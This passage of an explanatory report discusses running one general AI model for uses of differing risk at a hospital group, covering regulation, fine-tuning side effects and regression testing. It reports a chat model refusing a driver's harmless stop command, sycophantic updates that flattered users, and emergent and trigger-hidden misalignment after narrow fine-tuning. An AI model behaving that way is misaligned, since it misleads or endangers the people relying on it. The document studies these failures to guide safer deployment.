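A conversation can also become safety-critical midway. For example, a visitor might ask a hospital's visitor chatbot where to park near the emergency department and what it costs. She then writes that her father, in the passenger seat, has turned grey and is sweating. The chatbot's next answer is advice about how urgently he needs care, although its system prompt is still about parking.

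The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed this problem in an August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency would judge a conversation by the course it could realistically take, since a chat that begins with information can drift into telling people what to do. The FDA would also count sending everybody to the emergency department as a harm, so the group cannot solve the problem by treating every symptom as an emergency.

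The group could rate the whole visitors' chatbot at level D. Or it could leave the chatbot at QM and add a component that hands the conversation over as soon as a symptom appears. That component would then need level D itself, for the same reason that a monitor inherits the level of the function it watches. (Whether software can recognise the moment reliably is a problem of routing.)

### Rating decisions as well as systems

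Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to rate the criticality of systems and also of the decisions that an evaluation supports, such as whether to deploy. For each decision, developers should ask how much harm a bad choice could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover from it.

The group could offer its urgency advice at one clinic for a month and have a nurse read every conversation within minutes. If launching it was a mistake, the nurse would probably notice early, and the group could switch the service off. Or it could offer the service to all its patients without review, and perhaps learn of the mistake months later from a study of deaths. Both plans use the same model, but the group needs much more confidence in its evidence before it chooses the second.

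An evaluator's confidence that a failure rate is below some limit is separate from the rate itself. An evaluator might be 95% confident that the app gives dangerous advice less than once in 100,000 conversations, and so expect to be wrong about one in twenty such conclusions. That level of confidence may be enough for a trial the group can stop, but too low for a launch whose effects it would discover late.

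Classifying a use is also a decision of this kind. If the group wrongly rates a use as harmless, it will probably monitor that use lightly and so take longer to find the mistake. Accepting a new version of the model is another such decision. It affects all four uses on the same day, and the group can reverse it only while the provider still offers the old version.

### A court and a waterworks

The car standard counts only bodily injury, so the contract in the table has no level. But losing a lawsuit or the right to stay in a country can be comparably serious, and lawyers and litigants already use general models for such cases.

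In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers filed a document that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers stood by the decisions when their opponents challenged them, and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written the copies too, so the lawyers were in effect using the model to back up its own answer. The judge fined them $5,000.

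*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and does not consider the total high. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

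None of these figures is an error rate. Charlotin mostly includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out inventions that no judge noticed, and nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. We can learn more from the cases about who catches errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most involve people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. Like the patient at home, they have nobody trained to read the answer first. An invented decision is easy to look up, but a search of court records may not reveal another problem Hicks mentions, arguments that quietly hurt the client.

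A water company might use the model both to write customer leaflets and to summarise the night's alarms for the engineer who takes over the control room in the morning. If the summary omits a warning that chlorine dosing has stopped, the harm could be fatal (S3). Such warnings come a few times a year (E2). If the original alarm is still flashing on the control panel, nearly any engineer would notice it (C1), so the three ratings add up to 6, which requires only ordinary quality management. If the company has replaced the panel with the summary, C1 becomes C3 and the level rises to B.

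Even B may be too low. S3 is the highest severity in the car standard, whether one person dies or a hundred, because a car can hurt only a limited number of people. A water company needs a scale with severity levels above S3.

### How European law sorts the same model

Lawmakers, like engineers, can set requirements for the model or for its uses. The EU's AI Act does both. Since August 2025, providers of general models have had to document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever customers do with the model.

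The Act sets much stricter rules for high-risk uses, which fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in Annex III. The second is AI that is, or is part of, a product that already needs outside safety approval, as many medical devices do. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, provide for logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy.

These rules are not yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review describes the delay for high-risk systems as the main change. The dates below combine those in the original Act with the new ones listed by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

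| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general models | 2 August 2025 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

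The amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The same model can therefore be high-risk in some uses and not in others. The hospital's parking answers and contracts are not high-risk. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which may cover the urgency advice, and the dose check would probably count as a medical device. The high-risk rules don't apply to a lawyer who drafts a brief with the model, but they do apply to a court that uses it to research the law. The water company's leaflets are not high-risk, but its alarm summary is if it serves as a safety component of the water supply.

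A system's purpose also affects who is responsible for what. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives a general AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk system's supplier. If the hospital group builds its urgency app on a general model, the group has those duties, not the company that trained the model. If it buys a finished triage product instead, the vendor has the supplier's duties, and the group must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the product and monitor how it performs.

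When a customer changes a system's purpose in this way, the original supplier normally has to cooperate and give the customer the information it needs. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer can leave the hospital group with the full legal duty and less information for meeting it, although the general duty to inform companies that build on a model still applies.

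### The American test of intended use

In the United States, intended use determines whether software is a medical device. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the underlying technology does not determine this, and that labels, instructions and marketing count as evidence of intended use. It also explains that scheduling and billing software falls outside the guidance.

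In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports medical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that such software must meet to stay outside device regulation:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
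- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third condition. The urgency advice is therefore a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The dose check may escape regulation on an ordinary ward, because a nurse counts as a health professional and has time to review the reasons. It would not escape during a resuscitation, because the FDA holds that a professional is unlikely to have time for that review in an urgent task. One of the FDA's paired examples also depends on urgency. The agency does not plan to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does plan to enforce them if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

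The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software merely for recommending a single option, if that option is the only medically appropriate one and the software meets the other conditions. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) consider this the most important change in the guidance.

The fourth condition is hard to meet with a general model. The FDA recommends that the supplier describe the data behind the software, so that professionals can tell whether those data represent their patients. A hospital group that did not train the model will struggle to write that description.

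When a product combines device functions with other functions, the FDA reviews the device functions but may also consider how the other functions affect them. This is close to what engineers ask about interference.

The August discussion paper would sort generative AI devices more finely. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it would use two dimensions: what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. In the examples that Innolitics reports, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison-ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high, although both only give information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

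Patient-facing products may rank higher because patients cannot check the output. Higher-ranked products would need more evidence, and the FDA would evaluate the finished product as configured for use, not the general model alone. This is the separation the hospital group hopes for, but it is still only an idea. The paper is not even draft guidance, and its comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

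There are few precedents. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

The UK is still working out its rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September by the country's medicines and devices regulator, makes recommendations for a future framework under three headings: proportionate regulation over a product's whole life; responsibility and safe management across the health system; and trust, transparency and predictability. The commission's chairs write that the people they consulted debated how, rather than whether, to use AI in healthcare, and wanted accountability to remain clear.

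### When the provider disclaims medical use

Rules based on purpose have a weakness because the provider has a large say in what the purpose is. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product should support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every day. American law also exempts products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, as long as their makers do not claim that the products diagnose or treat a disease.

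The FDA says it regulates medical devices, not AI as such. The law firm Hall Render (2026) notes that the August paper is relevant only to functions that meet the definition of a device. This limits one of the paper's most useful ideas. According to Innolitics, the FDA would not regard advice as less directive just because the product adds "talk to your doctor". But a provider whose chatbot never counts as a device would not have to meet that standard.

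The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, so a disclaimer alone does not determine intended use in law. That inference is hard to make for a chatbot whose design suits recipes and homework equally well.

The interested parties disagree about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include providers of general models, supports the two dimensions in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition.

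European law leaves a similar gap. It defines a system's purpose largely by what the supplier writes in instructions and advertising. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that AI in regulated products can also be high-risk because of the realistic ways it could fail, whatever its stated purpose. This rule does not cover a general chatbot outside such products. A hospital that used the chatbot for questions about chest pain would take on a supplier's duties, but a private person asking the same questions would not.

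A disclaimer can be an honest and useful warning to the hospital group that nobody has assured the model for triage, but it does not change the hazard. The woman with the tight chest may be just as alone with a public chatbot as with the hospital's app, and the answer "wait until morning" would get the same ratings of S3, E4 and C3.

Regulators could treat known large-scale use as evidence of purpose. Providers might respond by refusing all health questions, which would also take sound advice away from people who have no other source. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right and what people would do without it, neither of which a hazard rating measures.

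The hospital group cannot rely on a disclaimer, because it states a medical purpose itself when it offers patients advice on how urgently they need care. It then needs to know from the provider how the model fails. In its paper, the FDA raises the possibility of a voluntary, confidential file in which providers would describe a model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and their plans for announcing updates. It also asks what would make such a file useful when providers have little incentive to disclose anything.

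## How training for one use changes the model's behaviour in another

Retraining the model does not change a task's hazard rating, but it may change the model's answers. The shared weights are an interference channel, so a change made for the letters could also affect the dose check. Nothing in the design prevents this, so people have to measure whether it happens and how much it affects the dose check's safety.

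### What one training step does

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, a program measures how far the model's answers to some examples fall short of the desired answers. This measure is called the loss. The program then calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these numbers is called the gradient. The program uses it to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

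Let g_letters be the gradient for letters, g_dose the gradient for dose questions, and η the size of the step. Training on letters subtracts η · g_letters from the weights. If the step is small, the loss on dose questions changes by about

−η · (g_letters · g_dose)

where the product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and a step size of 0.01, with g_letters = (2, −1) and g_dose = (1, 3). The dot product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, so a training step on letters lowers the loss on letters by about 0.05 but raises the loss on dose questions by about 0.01. The provider sees better letters, while the dose check has become slightly worse. If g_dose had been (1, 1), the same step would have improved both. The dose check stays the same only if the two terms of the dot product cancel. In a real model, most of these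 changes are tiny and many never alter an answer, but they can add up over thousands of steps.

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some keep the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, which still affects every request that passes through it.

### A reward that escaped its setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and during training OpenAI rewarded the model for a playful style when the Nerdy system prompt was present. The reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

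OpenAI gave the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Developers also reuse a model's answers as training examples, which can spread a habit further. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

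### Friendlier models made more medical errors

An increased tendency to agree with worried patients is harder to notice than an increase in mentions of goblins, and it matters more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested for this tendency directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer tone without changing the meaning or the facts. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune GPT-4o and four smaller models with public weights.

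The researchers gave the original and the warm models the same questions from four test sets. The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 points on average across the test sets. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief along with the question, much as the patient with the tight chest does when she adds that it is probably nothing.

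To test whether any retraining would have caused the damage, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning in general is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the two styles may differ in more than warmth. Differences in answer length also explained little of the gap.

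The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A provider that ran only those tests would have had little reason to hold back the new version.

The size of the effect in today's commercial models is uncertain. Their providers use more elaborate training, which might avoid the trade-off, and the study tested exam questions with a sad sentence added rather than real patients' messages. Ibrahim and colleagues raise similar doubts. They also found an effect, though weaker and less consistent, when they only asked for warmth in the system prompt. The hospital group could therefore cause the problem itself if its communications department added "be warm and reassuring" to a template that all four uses share.

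### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure in a live product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

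The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer who tests each change separately can miss this kind of harm, so the combined model has to be tested too.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

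OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. A hospital whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have had no particular reason to test it again.

### Good habits in conversation can be hazards in a car

Unlike sycophancy, which is a fault in almost any use, some traits help in a conversation but become dangerous elsewhere, as the voice-driving experiment by Feakins and colleagues illustrates. The experiment used 30 spoken commands, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. Speech-recognition software transcribed each command, and the model under test chose a script to control the car. The researchers measured the delay across the whole process.

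| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model's part alone | 105.1 s |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. A lawyer with a hard question may be willing to wait two minutes for a better answer, but a driver who wants to change lanes cannot wait that long. The researchers gave up on testing a larger reasoning model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow.

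When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose the command to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the software's default, but it is years older than the others, so its refusal is weak evidence about current models. Developers train models to refuse some requests because a refusal in a chat usually does little harm and may prevent some, but in this case it would have left the car moving.

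Chat models also guess at the meaning of garbled messages. In one run, the transcription software turned "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" into the word "you", and the model still chose to stop. In another, the software produced a sentence in Welsh, and the model still chose the script that the researchers' simple keyword rules would have chosen. Both guesses were lucky, and Feakins and colleagues count it as a hazard when a car acts on badly mistranscribed speech.

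The researchers claim only that such failures exist. The 57% to 70% agreement between the models and the keyword rules does not measure correct driving, because the rules themselves responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes.

The hospital's dose check could fail in the same three ways. It might refuse to discuss a fatal dose of morphine, take a minute to answer while a nurse waits at the bedside, or guess a child's weight when it is missing from the chart. These behaviours would do little harm in the visitors' chatbot.

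### Narrow training with broad effects

Side effects can also appear far from anything in the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks…*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. One harmful answer suggested that a bored user try old medicines from the bathroom cabinet. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

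The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure code, or on examples in which the user had asked for insecure code, say for a lesson. They therefore suspect that the model picks up the intent the examples imply as well as their content. Since they first released the result in February 2025, other groups have produced similar effects with bad advice on medicine, law, money and extreme sports.

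*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same features inside the network. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the shifts on unrelated test questions, which fits this explanation. A second explanation is that it is easier to train a model to behave badly in general than in only one area, because the general change requires a smaller adjustment to the weights.

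The 20% figure probably overstates how common the effect is. It comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, such as response length. Measured rates also change when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

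This fragility is only partly reassuring for the hospital group. It means most fine-tuning will not produce a malicious model, but also that nobody can reliably tell from the training examples whether a particular run will.

### Limiting the spread

Developers can reduce these side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models usually learnt to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping in time kept an average of 93% of the skill without the misalignment. Commercial fine-tuning services may not offer intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. Betley and colleagues' own training runs with one model had led them to doubt that stopping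 early would work.

Early stopping worked less well for medicine. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. The experiment's design partly explains this result, because the training taught the disregard for safety that the test measured. But 7 of the 12 models also became less truthful on general questions, and early stopping usually prevented that with little loss of task performance.

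Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five methods that a provider could build into its fine-tuning service. One adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model's predictions drift from those of the original:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ · (distance from the original model's predictions)

A larger λ holds the model closer to its old behaviour. The penalty suppressed misalignment, but it also made it harder for the model to learn an unusual kind of arithmetic, because a new skill requires new answers. The program measures how far the model has moved from its old behaviour only on the training examples. If these are all letters, the penalty does not measure changes in the model's answers about drug doses.

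Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing ordinary, helpful conversations into the training data. They chose conversations that a deliberately misaligned model predicted much less accurately than a well-behaved one did. No method was perfect, and the experiments used fairly small models.

More seriously, a remedy may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Further training on 10,000 good examples did not reliably remove this kind of hidden fault either. In another experiment, a model whose training included poisonous recipes only for fish dishes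 behaved well until someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

These experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, but they affect how the hospital group should test the dose check. The dose check receives a form with a drug, a weight and a kidney value, and returns a form. Tests typed into a chat window as questions could miss a fault that appears only in the real format.

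### Shared training can also help

As in the toy calculation, training a model for one use can make its behaviour in another better or worse. One of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold replies became more accurate, although nobody had taught it any facts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within what users have authorised better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI had changed the model's training at several stages, from the choice of data to the grading of answers.

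A hospital gains from such improvements without paying for them. If it refused every update because of possible side effects, its urgency advice would keep faults that the provider has already fixed. The group therefore needs a way to tell good updates from bad ones.

### Rerunning the critical tests

In regression testing, software engineers rerun old tests on a new version to find out whether anything has stopped working. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks that people had found in earlier rounds of testing. The hospital group should likewise rerun the tests for its urgency advice and dose check after every change made for any of the four uses, including a new model version, fine-tuning or an edit to a shared system prompt. It should also run the tests on a schedule, because a provider may change a model without much notice.

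Suppose the provider releases a version that writes better letters. The group sets its limits in advance and runs the old and new versions on the same cases, in the format each product uses. The numbers below are invented.

| Test | Old version | New version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that staff find clear, out of 200 | 164 | 182 | At least 160 | Pass |
| Minor complaints sent to hospital, out of 600 | 60 | 40 | At most 70 | Pass |
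| Emergencies missed, plainly described, out of 200 | 3 | 3 | At most 4 | Pass |
| Emergencies missed, patient plays them down, out of 200 | 4 | 17 | At most 4 | **Fail** |
| Proper dose questions refused, out of 500 | 0 | 6 | 0 | **Fail** |
| Slowest answer from the dose check | 4 s | 19 s | 10 s | **Fail** |

An overall score would have hidden the worst of these results. Across the 1,000 urgency cases, the new version makes 60 errors and the old one 67, so it looks better. But missed emergencies rise from 7 to 20, and the total falls only because the new version sends fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. The group has to set a separate limit for each dangerous failure and must not let a gain elsewhere make up for it. (These limits are meant to catch a change for the worse. They are far too loose to show that the advice is safe, which takes many more tests.)

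The group should also compare the two versions case by case. Among the emergencies that patients played down, the new version gets 14 wrong that the old one got right, and corrects one of the old one's errors. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, at least 14 of the 15 would be for the worse only about once in 2,000 times. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the group should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change between runs.

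A clinician then reads the 14 conversations. In most of them, the new version begins by agreeing with the patient that the problem is probably nothing. The group can accept the update for letters, but it has to keep the urgency advice and the dose check on the old version for as long as the provider offers that version, or switch them off until a corrected version passes.

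## Isolating critical uses with separate conversations, servers, copies or models

The hospital group has to run its uses separately if it wants to move its letters to the new version while keeping its urgency advice and dose check on the old one. It can separate them slightly, by keeping their conversations apart, or completely, by removing the general model from the critical uses. The table lists seven steps, roughly from the cheapest to the most thorough.

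| Step | What it stops | What the uses still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate conversations and memory | Text from one use turning up in another | Accounts, servers, weights | Loss of useful context |
| 2. Separate accounts and caches | One use exhausting another's quota or revealing its text | Servers, weights | Repeated computation |
| 3. Reserved capacity | Most delays from other uses' traffic | Serving software, data centre, weights | Idle chips |
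| 4. Fixed version on dedicated servers | Unplanned changes to the model or its software | Everything the model had already learnt | Hardware, staff, missed improvements |
| 5. Separately tuned copy | Side effects of later training for other uses | Most of what the original model learnt | A second model to test |
| 6. Different, narrower model | Some of the general model's mistakes | Possibly training data or an underlying model | Possibly weaker answers |
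| 7. No general model | All of the general model's mistakes | Patient records, network, staff | Rigid rules that cannot read free text |

A higher step does not replace the lower ones. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers can still mix up two patients' conversations if its software is badly written.

### Separate conversations, memory and caches

Separating conversations is easy and works well, because a model's weights don't change when it answers. If the product leaves the parking conversation out of the text it gives the model for the dose check, nothing the visitor wrote can reach the check.

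Memory features weaken this separation. Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note that a user "worries about small things", saved during a chat about visiting hours, could lead the chatbot to understate the urgency of her chest pain in a later conversation.

OpenAI partly addressed this problem with ChatGPT Health. According to its launch announcement, Health is a separate space within ChatGPT with its own memories and additional encryption. ChatGPT stores Health conversations, files and connected apps apart from other chats, and OpenAI does not use the conversations to train its foundation models. Information from Health never flows into ordinary chats, but ChatGPT may use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, to answer a question in Health.

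This one-way barrier protects privacy. For safety, what flows into health conversations matters more, because health answers are the critical ones and can still draw on less critical conversations. That material can help, for example when a user has mentioned in a chat about recipes that she is pregnant. But IEC 61508 would require a critical function to check such input before using it. Separating the data also does not change the model's weights, and Mount Sinai's researchers found that Health missed emergencies despite the separation.

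Separate accounts prevent one use from exhausting another's request limit. Providers usually limit how many requests an account can send per minute. If all four uses share an account, a rush of visitors' questions during a snowstorm could use up the limit, and the provider would then reject the dose checks.

Different accounts may still share a cache. Servers keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed, which saves a lot of work when thousands of requests begin with the same system prompt. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that servers with several customers look up these results by the text alone, regardless of who sent it. A request that matches stored text gets its answer sooner, so a fast answer can reveal that someone else has sent the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) considers an attacker who is an ordinary user with no access to the server.

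This is mainly a threat to privacy, because reusing a stored result should not change the answer. Still, anyone can type into the visitors' chatbot, so the group has good reason to keep its cache separate from that of the app in which patients describe their symptoms. With separate caches, the servers have to process common documents once for each use. *CachePrune* proposes a compromise in which users share only the stored results that the system has not identified as sensitive.

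### Faults that cross shared servers

A fault in the software that runs a model can change its answers even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

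On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers began making very unlikely words probable, so some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It sometimes corrupted the step that picks out the most probable next words. This happened only for certain sizes of batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, so whether a customer got a bad answer could depend on how many other people were using the server.

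A hospital that had chosen Sonnet 4 would have seen no new version, and so would have had no reason to rerun its tests. Scheduled tests could also have missed the routing fault. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server, a test with 200 cases would never have reached those servers about one time in five, and sticky routing probably made such a miss more likely. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

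The hospital would also have struggled to find the cause. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each organisation in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. The group can see its own prompts and documents, but it has to ask the provider which servers, caches and networks its uses share.

### Answers that vary with the server's load

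Even servers that work correctly can give different answers to the same question depending on how busy they are, because of rounding. AI chips often calculate with 16-bit numbers that hold only two or three significant digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, the total is about 1.008. If it starts with 0.0016 and 1, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the total is exactly 1.

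Servers add numbers in whichever order is fastest for the current batch, whose size depends on how many requests arrive together. This usually doesn't affect the answer. But the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference caused by the order of addition can change which one ranks higher. Everything after that token may then differ too.

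Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a Qwen model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always selecting the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight. When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same.

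*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the content of the other requests in a batch does not matter. Visitors' messages about parking can therefore affect the dose check through batching only by their number and length.

The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. Across these configurations, one small reasoning model's score on a set of only 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point, and with 32-bit calculations it was close to zero.

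The main consequence for the hospital is that a borderline dose might pass at three in the morning and fail during the morning rush. The experiments don't suggest that a busy server is wrong more often. But a single passed test is weak evidence when the model only narrowly favors one answer over another, so the group should run critical cases several times and at different loads.

The group could instead demand repeatable answers, which would also let it reproduce what the nurse saw when investigating an accident. In an experiment by Gond and colleagues, a server processing a batch of 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the other ten also had to use slower calculations, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

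Newer methods have less overhead. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server first generates text quickly. For requests that need repeatable output, it then rechecks the text in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to control its shape, and produces 15% to 324% more output than the batch-independent method. *Vosti* (2026) stresses that the whole system has to be repeatable, since a correct calculation does not help if the scheduler or cache supplies different input. A repeatable system can still make mistakes, such as approving a wrong dose, and will repeat them whenever it gets the same input.

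### Reserved capacity and priority queues

Load has a much larger effect on delay than on wording. While a server works on a request, it has to store intermediate results for every token of the input and of the answer so far. Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, derive a limit from this. Let l be the number of input tokens, o the number of output tokens, λ the average number of requests that arrive per step (the time the server needs to generate one token for each running request), and M the number of tokens that fit in memory. Waiting times grow without limit, whatever the scheduler does, if

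λ · average of (l · o + (o + o²) / 2) > M

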